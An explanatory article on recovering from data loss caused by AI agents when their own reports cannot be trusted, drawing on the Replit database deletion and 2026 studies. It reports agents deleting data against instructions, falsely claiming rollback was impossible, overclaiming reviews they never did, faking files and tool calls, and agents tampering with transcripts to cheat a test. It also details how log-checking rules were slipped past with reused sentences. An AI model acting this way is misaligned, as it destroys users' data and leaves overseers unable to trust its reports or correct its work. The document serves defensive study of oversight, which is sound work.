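# Recovering from an AI agent's actions without relying on its own account

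## What recovery needs when the agent writes its own report

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a database connection or a web service. Agents can edit files, change databases and send messages, and they usually write a summary of what they did when a task is over. If something went wrong, that summary tends to be the first description of the damage that anyone reads, and it may be incomplete or false. Recovery means finding out what the agent changed and repairing it. People can rely on the agent's summary to do this, or they can look for evidence that the agent did not write, such as logs kept by other programs and copies of the data stored where the agent could not reach them.

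In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was nine days into building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from descriptions in plain language. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. SaaStr's own write-up counts eleven such warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. Fortune (2025) put the loss at records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of this one. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to a July 19 post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025).

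The agent explained the deletion by saying that it ran `npm run db:push` after the database appeared empty, as quoted in *Artificial intelligence*, a report from the German technology publication heise. Commands with names like this make a database match the table definitions in a project's code. Prisma, which makes such a tool, warns that these commands delete any data that no longer fits those definitions, and says they are meant for development. Replit at that time used a single database for preview, testing and the live app, so a development command could reach live data. The freeze didn't block the command because it was only written in the agent's instructions, and SaaStr says that Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a freeze.

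Evidence against the agent's claim about rollback was available throughout. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback also discards database changes, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Masad attributed the mistake to the agent's lack of access to the proper internal documentation. SaaStr wrote that the false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

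Some headlines made the case sound bigger than it was. Lemkin called the app a demo, heise reports, though the data were real and around 100 hours of work were lost to the incident. The Stack noted that Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Much of the public record comes from screenshots of the agent's answers to his questions. The agent's confession, quoted by heise and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, includes the command, the claim to have "panicked" and the exact counts of deleted records. SaaStr later gave the same counts without saying whether anyone had checked them against the restored database. The agent was wrong about the rollback. It may well have been right about the rest, but screenshots of its answers cannot show whether it was.

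Agents in other products have continued to delete data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the coding agent Claude Code deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to modify only a test copy. A person watching the screen has little chance to stop deletions this fast, so the remaining option is to recover the data afterwards.

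### Agent, harness, account and record

A language model by itself only produces text. A second program, the harness, sends the model its task, runs any tool called in the reply, and passes the output back. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. Usually the harness also stores a record of the run in a file or database.

The account is what the agent says it did. It includes the closing summary, any commentary during the work, and answers to later questions. In the Replit case, the agent was Anthropic's Claude models working through Replit's tools, Replit's platform served as the harness, and Lemkin's screenshots show the account.

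The agent's account is easy to confuse with the harness's record, because the harness copies the agent's text into the record alongside the tool calls and their outputs. A line stating that all tests pass may be the output of the test program, or it may be the agent's remark about tests it never ran. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to examine such records, labels each passage by author. It uses one label for the agent's own words, another for tool output that the harness filed, and a third for anything from a party outside the harness.

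Tool output in a record is better evidence than the agent's commentary because it comes from the program that did the work. But it still reaches the reader through the harness, and harnesses leave things out. Dai and colleagues found an example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, then saves a record that omits both the reply and the rejection. Rejections of this or one similar kind left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second log outside the harness. They call a record "hearsay" when nothing supports it except its writer's word, after the courtroom rule that a party's statement about its own conduct does not prove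 that conduct.

### Establishing what happened and putting the state back

To recover from an agent's actions, someone has to find out which rows, files and messages the agent touched and when, and restore as much of the earlier state as possible.

Restoring the data and establishing what happened are separate tasks, and either can succeed without the other. Lemkin had the data back by July 19, but on July 20 Masad was still promising a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", as NDTV reports. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's admission that it deleted the files through carelessness. That account was true,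 but Cross writes that the files were recovered only because the storage service Dropbox kept a version history outside Claude's reach.

Restoring the system can also interfere with investigating what the agent did. According to the 2025 guide quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback discarded the agent's conversation context along with the database changes. Such a rollback may erase part of the evidence, so it makes sense to copy the logs and the conversation first.

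A false account from the agent harms both the investigation and the repair. Investigators look where the agent points them, and an account that leaves something out gives them no reason to look further. During the repair, a false account can lead people to abandon data they could have recovered, as nearly happened at SaaStr, or to restore to the wrong moment. Replit's current documentation warns that after restoring a production database, users can go back to a still earlier point but not forward again. A user who relies on the agent for the time of the damage and restores too far back could therefore lose good data.

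### How much data and how much time

Engineers plan for data loss by setting two targets in advance. One of these, the recovery point objective, limits how much recent data a restore may lose. *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage. *Recovery Point Objective (RPO)*, from Virginia's state technology agency VITA, also defines it as a length of time, the longest period of data loss that would be tolerable. The length of time is easier to work with. A company whose only protection is a copy made every midnight loses 23 hours of data if the system fails at 23:00, so it cannot meet a one-hour objective.

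TechTarget's *RPO vs. RTO* describes the recovery time objective as the maximum acceptable downtime for a system or business process. An organisation can do well on one target and badly on the other, for instance if its copy is complete and up to date but takes two days to load.

Both definitions are written for outages, which are easy to notice. After an agent deletes data, the system may keep running while customers add good data. If the owner later restores the whole database to the moment before the deletion, everything added since is lost unless someone saves it separately. The amount lost then depends on how long the deletion went unnoticed, no matter how recent the last backup was. Finding out what happened also takes time, which counts against the recovery time objective if the system has to stay offline meanwhile. An agent that deletes the wrong rows and reports success therefore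 makes both targets harder to meet.

### The design assumption

A recovery system for agents needs a rule that people repairing the damage may use the agent's account as a lead, but that no recovery decision may depend on the account being true.

A recovery decision here means any choice about whether to restore, from which copy, to which moment, which rows to bring back and whom to notify, including a decision that nothing needs repair. One way to apply the rule is to suppose that every sentence of the agent's account is false and ask whether the decision would still stand. The Replit agent named the command it had run. If an engineer found that command in the database's own log, they could restore to just before the logged time, and the decision would rest on the log. The agent also said that no backup existed. Giving up for that reason would have meant relying on the agent's word alone.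 Negative claims, such as that no backup exists or that nothing else changed, need particular care because a person who believes them stops looking.

An agent's account is often correct and can be the fastest way to locate a fault, and the rule still lets people use it for that. The rule's main drawback is that someone has to set up the other evidence in advance and collect it on every run, including runs where the account would have been enough.

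SaaStr drew a similar lesson from its own case and called for backup and recovery procedures that do not depend on the AI having correct information. After the incident, Replit gave the agent access to internal documentation, which should make its statements about rollback more accurate. Replit also changed the databases in ways that help even when the agent is wrong about those changes. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a separate development database, and users can restore the production database to any second within a set window, seven days by default.

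The rule applies whatever the agent's intent. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case that looks like plain error. A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had succeeded and moved the files one by one to a place that did not exist, which destroyed them. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and declared that stage of the work complete. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it still acted as if the files were in the new folder. Vanlightly concludes that agents may be poorly suited to repairing damage they caused, because the failure that caused the damage also corrupts the repair.

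The Replit case is harder to classify. Lemkin accused the agent of lying and of inventing data and reports to cover up bugs. Masad's remark about the missing documentation suggests that the agent did not know about the rollback, and Fortune leaves both explanations open. In either case, the person restoring the database needs the same facts from the same sources. Evidence such as logs and backups has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent could delete it by accident as well as to deceive. Intent does matter when deciding whether to keep using the agent.

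### An invented example

The following case is invented so that recovery methods can be compared on the same numbers. An agent works on a shop's order database from 14:00 to 14:40 and reports that it removed 300 duplicate orders.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent's run begins |
| 14:00 to 14:12 | Customers place 30 new orders |
| 14:12 | The agent deletes 1,200 orders, all from earlier days; 900 of them are genuine |
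| 14:20 | The agent sends 40 cancellation emails |
| 14:40 | The run ends and the agent delivers its report |
| 14:12 to 15:00 | Customers place 120 new orders |
| 15:00 | The shop's staff notice the loss |

The report is accurate about the 300 duplicates, which were deleted, but it omits the 900 genuine orders, the emails and the time of the deletion. An employee who checked only the claim about the duplicates would find them gone and conclude that the job went well.

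A full repair would bring back the 900 genuine orders, leave out the 300 duplicates and keep all 150 new orders. Restoring the whole database cannot do this on its own. A restore to just before 14:12 brings back all 1,200 deleted orders, including the duplicates, and loses the 120 orders that came in afterwards. If the staff know only when the run began and restore to 14:00, they lose all 150 new orders. The shop has to deal with the emails separately because they are an external effect, meaning one outside the systems that a restore can reach.

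Restoring to 14:12 loses 48 minutes of orders, so a shop would miss a recovery point objective of 15 minutes unless the staff saved the new orders first. Orders arrive at 2.5 a minute, so each further minute before anyone notices loses another 2.5 orders. The staff also have to find out that 14:12 is the right moment to restore to. The agent's report can narrow their search to the order table and the 40 minutes of the run, but they need a second source for the minute of the deletion and a third to learn whether any emails went out.

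## How often agents misreport their work

The agent in the shop example gave a report that was true but incomplete. Agents also report work that they never did. In 2026 several research teams compared agents' reports with the records of their runs to measure how often the reports were incomplete or false. Most of the teams studied coding agents.

### Claims of a complete review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents finish a long review and whether they admit it when they don't. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. Three are reviews of code: a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are document reviews, one of 240 mathematical proofs and one of a software team's backlog of 519 files. All the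 tools worked, and the material was small enough for the proprietary models to take in at once. The prompt also asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

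The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line found in no other file. This is a lenient test, since one line of a long file is enough. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then compared the agent's reply and saved report with the list of untouched files, and sorted each incomplete run into one of three groups:

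- Admission: the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything.
- Omission: the agent did not mention the gap, but did not claim a full review either.
- Explicit overclaim: the agent claimed to have read files in full, including at least one that it never touched.

Smyth and colleagues call a run misleading if it involves omission or explicit overclaim. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading, and explicit overclaims alone made up 52.8%. In one such overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full.

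| Model | Runs | Incomplete | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
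| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Models with similar overall rates of misleading reports can mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim, but in two thirds of its incomplete runs it didn't mention what was missing. Claude Fable 5 had almost the same share of misleading reports, but nearly all of them contained false claims.

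The researchers planted between one and four defects in each task. Agents missed 58.2% of them in runs with an explicit overclaim, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. The difference seems to come mostly from evidence the agents didn't read. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% when they had not. Agents missed even more defects, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted a gap, but their readers knew the review was unfinished.

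These rates don't describe agent work in general. The team built tasks that demanded thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and it tuned them mainly against Claude Opus. The judge model labelled every incomplete run eight times and gave the same label each time for 91.1% of them, but it could still have repeated the same mistake.

Giving the agent more help with the reading only partly reduced the problem. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, additional agents that the main agent starts and supervises. Subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. Among incomplete runs, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But there were far fewer incomplete runs, so the number of misleading runs fell from 276 to 183 out of 600.

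Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, though they did not test this. After OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company introduced training on impossible tasks that rewarded models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

### False claims in everyday work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports from ordinary work instead of a benchmark. They took at most one report from each session they sampled from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that software developers agreed to share. They called a claim unfaithful if the session's records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of 435 reports,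 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

To see what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers collected a different set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories. The shares add up to slightly over 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share | Example |
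|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without having isolated the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as live and healthy, but the health check had tested an older version |

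In most of these examples the agent had done real work. The health check in the last row did run and pass, but someone deciding whether to roll back that service could see that result and still be wrong about which version was running.

Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded model and tool time. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, and a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude gaps when the user was reading or typing, so they do not measure human effort. They include time spent finishing or repairing the work when correcting the statement was not enough.

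Yang and colleagues found their disputed claims through an earlier and larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 20,574 real sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. This figure doesn't measure the share of sessions with a false report, and it leaves out every false report that no one noticed or challenged.

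More serious misreports may be harder to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure compiled from Reddit posts, including agents misrepresenting their actions. Participants considered the failures they rated as more severe to be harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, not a test of what people notice, but they suggest that counts of complaints understate serious cases.

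Between February 2025 and April 2026, Tang and colleagues found fewer episodes per user message over time, but inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of them. That growth was not statistically significant when code-editor and command-line sessions were each analysed separately. Inaccurate reporting is more common in command-line sessions, which became more numerous over the period, so the changing mix of sessions may explain some of the rise. In 90.50% of all episodes, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust, and the researchers classed the damage as hard to reverse in just eleven.

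### What accurate reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of a run its report mentions at all. They also used SWE-chat, in a release with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and compared the agent's last message in each session with the log of its tool calls. Their omission measure is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

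omission = 1 − (logged actions that at least one claim matches ÷ all logged actions)

A score of 0 means the report refers to every action, and a score of 1 means it refers to none. The average over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so on average a report referred to about one action in eleven.

Much of this follows from how the measure works. Each claim can match only one action, so a sentence about twelve edited files accounts for at most one of the edits. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A session with those numbers cannot score below 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93, however careful its report is. The measure also gives a directory listing the same weight as a deletion. A high score therefore shows that reports are short, but not that they leave out anything important.

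The researchers also tested how much could be reconstructed from the report alone by asking a model to list the actions it implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list against the log with F1, which combines precision (how much of the list is right) and recall (how much of the log the list covers) into a number between 0 and 1. The average was 0.202. Even a perfect score would have recovered only the types of action, and a repair also requires knowing which files or rows were involved.

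Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from their measure of unsupported claims because it failed a check by hand. Where simple rules could not match a claim to the log, they used a model to classify the claim as supported or unsupported. This method classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. The researchers then checked 99 of the model's cases by hand. The model had labeled 67% of them as supported, compared with 36% for the human coder. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. Their omission measure uses some of the same model's matches, but they point out that a model that accepts matches too readily can only make reports look more complete than they are.

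They also compared reports with the plans agents had stated earlier in the session. The more a run differed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the run. The comparison is coarse because it uses only the order of the six action types. If the result holds, a report is least informative about the steps the agent had not announced in advance.

For recovery, an omission can do more harm than a false statement. Investigators can test a false statement against the log, and a contradiction shows them where to look. To notice an omission, they first need a complete list of changes from some other source. In one OverclaimBench run, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, and every other number in its statement was correct, but it had never opened 85 of the files, including one with a defect that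 it missed.

An incomplete review can be repeated, but omitted changes are harder to fix because the shop's staff cannot restore 900 orders or correct 40 emails they don't know about. A report can safely skip most of what an agent read. To be enough for a repair, though, it must list everything the agent changed or sent, which a message with four claims rarely does.

### Agents that do other work

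The SWE-chat studies draw on the same collection, which also supplies over a quarter of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' data. Developers volunteered the logs in this collection, and most of its sessions come from one product, Claude Code. So the agreement between these studies is weak evidence about agents doing other kinds of work.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping, payments and similar errands. Each run put the agent under some pressure, such as an instruction from an apparent authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. A judge model then compared what the agent told the user with what the agent had observed and done. It distinguished falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment (omitting a material fact the agent knew) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). Failures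 that the agent reported honestly did not count as any of these.

The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most of the cases were falsification. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another task, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote a text file under the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. That agent scored higher on task completion than one that told the user about the problem.

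Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs among the 472 that the judge could decide, but it misled in 36 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench. A model's rate on one kind of task evidently doesn't transfer to another. The rates in AgentDecept also come from runs under deliberate pressure, so they don't estimate how often agents deceive in normal use.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar behaviour in 11 older models that had to read or download documents in fields such as medicine and law. The researchers had disabled some of the tools. When the agents could not open a file they needed, they answered without mentioning the failure in 27.5% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the model. Several models wrote a fake file and passed it off as the download.

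Misreporting therefore extends well beyond coding. But both studies used test environments, so they don't show how often agents misreport live work in email or payments.

### Confessions after an incident

When something has gone wrong, people tend to ask the agent what it did, as Lemkin did after the Replit deletion. People rarely accept blame without a reason, but that isn't grounds for trusting a language model's confession more than its claims of success. The model generates its confession the same way as its original report, from the text in its context, which now includes the user's accusation. The confession may be accurate, and it may name the command to look for, but like the rest of the agent's account it is only a lead.

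Some evidence suggests that models confess to things that are not true of them. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as making up citations, on 17.5% to 20.0% of the questions about them. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. The evidence is indirect because the questions concerned general traits, not particular past actions. A model may also have such a trait without special training.

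An agent's confession about a particular action can also be impossible to confirm. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that agents had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. For 56 of them, about one in seven, the records did not contain enough evidence to establish the truth.

The best case for confessions comes from models trained to make them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a confession after its answer, listing the instructions the answer should have followed and stating whether it did. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowered the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. This figure appears to be a share of all answers. If so, the model failed to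 confess a larger share of its violations.

Most of the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. This is a serious weakness in a recovery. The Gemini CLI agent that destroyed a user's files went on acting as if it had moved them safely, and honesty training would not have made it aware of the loss. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a model may answer honestly when asked about a problem but not mention one that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI presents the method as a proof of concept for monitoring models. Used this way, trained confessions could give investigators better leads, which they would check against the logs like any others.

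### Whether a detector can solve the problem

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that checks agents' reports automatically. It uses the model GPT-6 Astra, with guidance based on their four categories. FaithDetector picks out the claims in a report that can be checked, compares each one with the log of the work that led up to the report, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence for the label.

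On 2,356 claims from 409 real reports, FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The same model reached 80.42% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector missed about 13 in every 100 unfaithful claims (86.98% recall), and about 9 in every 100 of its alarms were false (90.93% precision). This is accurate enough to be a useful routine check before someone accepts an agent's work.

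But FaithDetector checks only the claims in a report. Given the shop agent's report, it would correctly pass the claim about the duplicates but miss the genuine orders and the emails. A different tool could start from the log and list every change missing from the report. It would catch omissions much better, but it would depend even more on the log being complete.

Both kinds of tool depend on an accurate log. The harness usually writes that log, and Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can drop tool calls without leaving a visible gap. If a command is missing from the log, FaithDetector may flag a true statement about it as unsupported, and if a deletion is missing, it may pass a false statement that nothing was deleted. The scores above cannot reveal such errors because the human annotators worked from the same logs, and the researchers excluded claims that the annotators could not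 settle. OverclaimBench has a similar weakness, since an honest agent would appear to overclaim if the transcript were missing one of its file reads.

Reading the log more closely does not help much. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the best model detected about half of the altered records and a human panel about a third. Agents can also corrupt the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the test's scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A detector that relied on the transcripts would have counted the faked calls as proof that the work was done.

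## Recording the run from outside the agent and its harness

If a harness leaves a command out of its log, investigators cannot use that log to find the gap in the agent's report. They need a log from a program that the harness does not control. The model's provider receives each prompt, the operating system starts each process, and the database executes each query, so each can keep its own log.

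The table compares five places to record a run. The operator is whoever runs the agent's machine and the recording programs.

| Log | Who writes it | What it covers | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness's log | The harness | The agent's text, its tool calls and their outputs | Anything the harness drops, and the inner workings of scripts | The harness, or an agent that can write to the file |
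| Proxy on model traffic | A program that relays requests to the model | Every request and reply | What the tools did, and any output that never goes back to the model | The operator |
| Kernel log | A tracing program with administrator rights | Processes, files and network connections on one machine | The reason for an action, and changes inside remote services | The operator, or anyone with administrator rights |
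| Log of the database or cloud service | The service | The requests it received, with times and credentials | Everything that happened elsewhere | The service's administrators |
| Provider's stored copy | The company that runs the model | Calls to the model | What the tools did, and any calls the provider did not store | The provider |

No single log covers a whole run. In the shop example, a proxy would log the model's call to run a clean-up script, and the kernel log would show the script starting and connecting to the database. Only the database would log the deletion.

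### What readers can learn from the harness's log

The harness's log takes no extra work to collect. Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could tell when it was wrong, using five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks. Three harnesses (aider, cline and opencode) are developer products, and two (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) are research tools. Eight tasks recreated production failures using invented data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each task twice in each harness, for a total of 140 runs of up to seven minutes each.

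Three models and a panel of volunteers then read the records, along with the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes. They had to name the fault the agent was working on and quote the passages they relied on. A quotation counted as corroborated if fixed rules traced it to anything other than the agent's own words. This standard is lenient because it accepts tool output that the harness recorded.

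The researchers also asked whether anyone had altered the record. They copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, either removing an entry, rewriting one (turning a failed test into a pass, for example), or adding one for something that never happened. They refined the changes until a model that compared the two versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The results therefore apply to careful alterations, and cruder ones would be easier to notice.

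| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations corroborated, by the rules | Quotations corroborated, by the reader's own account | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

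The record helped the models find the fault, since none of them could name it in more than 17% of runs when given only the final code. But all three overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. When a model writes "confirmed by the log", it may be quoting the agent's own claim.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the best balance of hits and false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged more of the altered records, and the gap between its hit rate and its false alarm rate was just as wide, but it would be hard to use because it raised so many false alarms. At these rates, if ten records in a thousand were altered, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about five of them along with 51 unaltered records, while Gemini would flag eight or nine along with 413 unaltered ones.

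Missing entries were especially hard to notice. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues made aider omit a model's reply from its record in 14 runs. They asked two of the models directly whether each record was faithful, and neither could tell the incomplete records from honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted seven of the 14 incomplete records and five of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro doubted eight of the incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones.

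In another 14 runs, aider added a sentence claiming that every test had passed. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted all 14 records when asked directly whether they could be trusted, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. An investigator who uses a model to summarise a log should therefore also ask it whether the log can be trusted, though that will not help with missing entries.

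### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

An outside ledger is a log of the run written by a process that neither the agent nor the harness controls. A harness can write anything in its own record, but it has to call the model and act on its environment to do any work. Dai and colleagues used a proxy to log every request to the model and every reply, and a tracing tool to log the processes that started and the files that changed. Both tools wrote to an append-only database, with a hash chain linking the entries. Another process copied the harness's record as it grew, so that later edits to the file would show.

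The researchers then split the record and the ledger into small units, such as one passage of the agent's text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. A program compared the units in both directions:

- If the ledger has a unit that the record lacks, the harness omitted it.
- If the record has a unit that the ledger lacks, someone fabricated or rewrote it.

This comparison doesn't depend on a reader's judgement, but it needs a short set of rules for each harness, because each stores its record in a different format. It also needs exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. An early draft exempted any passage containing one of aider's standard error messages. The researchers dropped that rule because a harness could have hidden a false entry by including such a message. The final exemptions depend on the record's structure instead of its wording.

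For the main test, the researchers fixed all the rules before producing any records. They ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5, which gave 84 records, and made 66 altered copies. The comparison detected 64 of the 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from different tasks, all 199 produced findings, so the rules were not simply too loose to detect anything.

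The comparison reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, and entries were in fact missing from all 15. These were among the 19 SWE-agent runs with unrecorded rejections, so the comparison overlooked the other four. SWE-agent's records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because the model sent several calls at once, and 14 because they contained an argument it doesn't accept. The researchers could not explain the remaining two. SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it rejected, so their absence from the records would not have hidden any damage.

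The clean result also depended on earlier work with these formats. In a previous test, the method wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, even with the exemptions the researchers had planned. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the proxy never receives it. After the researchers added more exemptions, only one false alarm remained. A new harness would probably need similar adjustments.

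A harness could also try to exploit the rules. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip one false entry into each of 100 records. The original rules caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same run, because they checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. A one-line fix, made after the first 50 attempts, caught all of the second 50 but also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 honest cline records.

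Simply giving a reader the ledger achieved much less. On the Claude-driven runs, the rate at which the models named the fault changed by two percentage points or less. The researchers did not test whether readers with the ledger would notice more alterations.

### A false test result that reached the model

A log of model traffic cannot reveal false information in a harness's record if the harness also gave that information to the model. Dai and colleagues modified mini-swe-agent so that whenever the task's test failed, the harness replaced the output with a passing result before sending it to the model or recording it. The proxy then logged the false result as part of the next request to the model, so its log matched the harness's record.

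Only the exit code revealed the change. When a program finishes, it returns a number to the operating system, and by convention any nonzero number means failure. The process log had preserved the test program's failure code. A check that compared this code with the reported result caught all 11 runs in which the harness had falsified a test result, and flagged none of the 14 ordinary runs. In three other runs, the modified harness had no failing result to falsify.

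The agent fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 modified runs despite the false results. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly concluded from the record alone that the fault remained, but when it also had the ledger, it wrongly concluded that the agent had fixed it. An outside log can therefore mislead a reader who assumes that everything in it is true. The proxy can establish what the harness sent the model, but not whether it was correct.

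An exit code is useful for tests because tests are designed to fail when something is wrong. It is of little use for checking most other work. A script that deletes 1,200 orders instead of 300 will normally exit with code zero, since the database carried out the script's commands.

### Watching processes and files with eBPF

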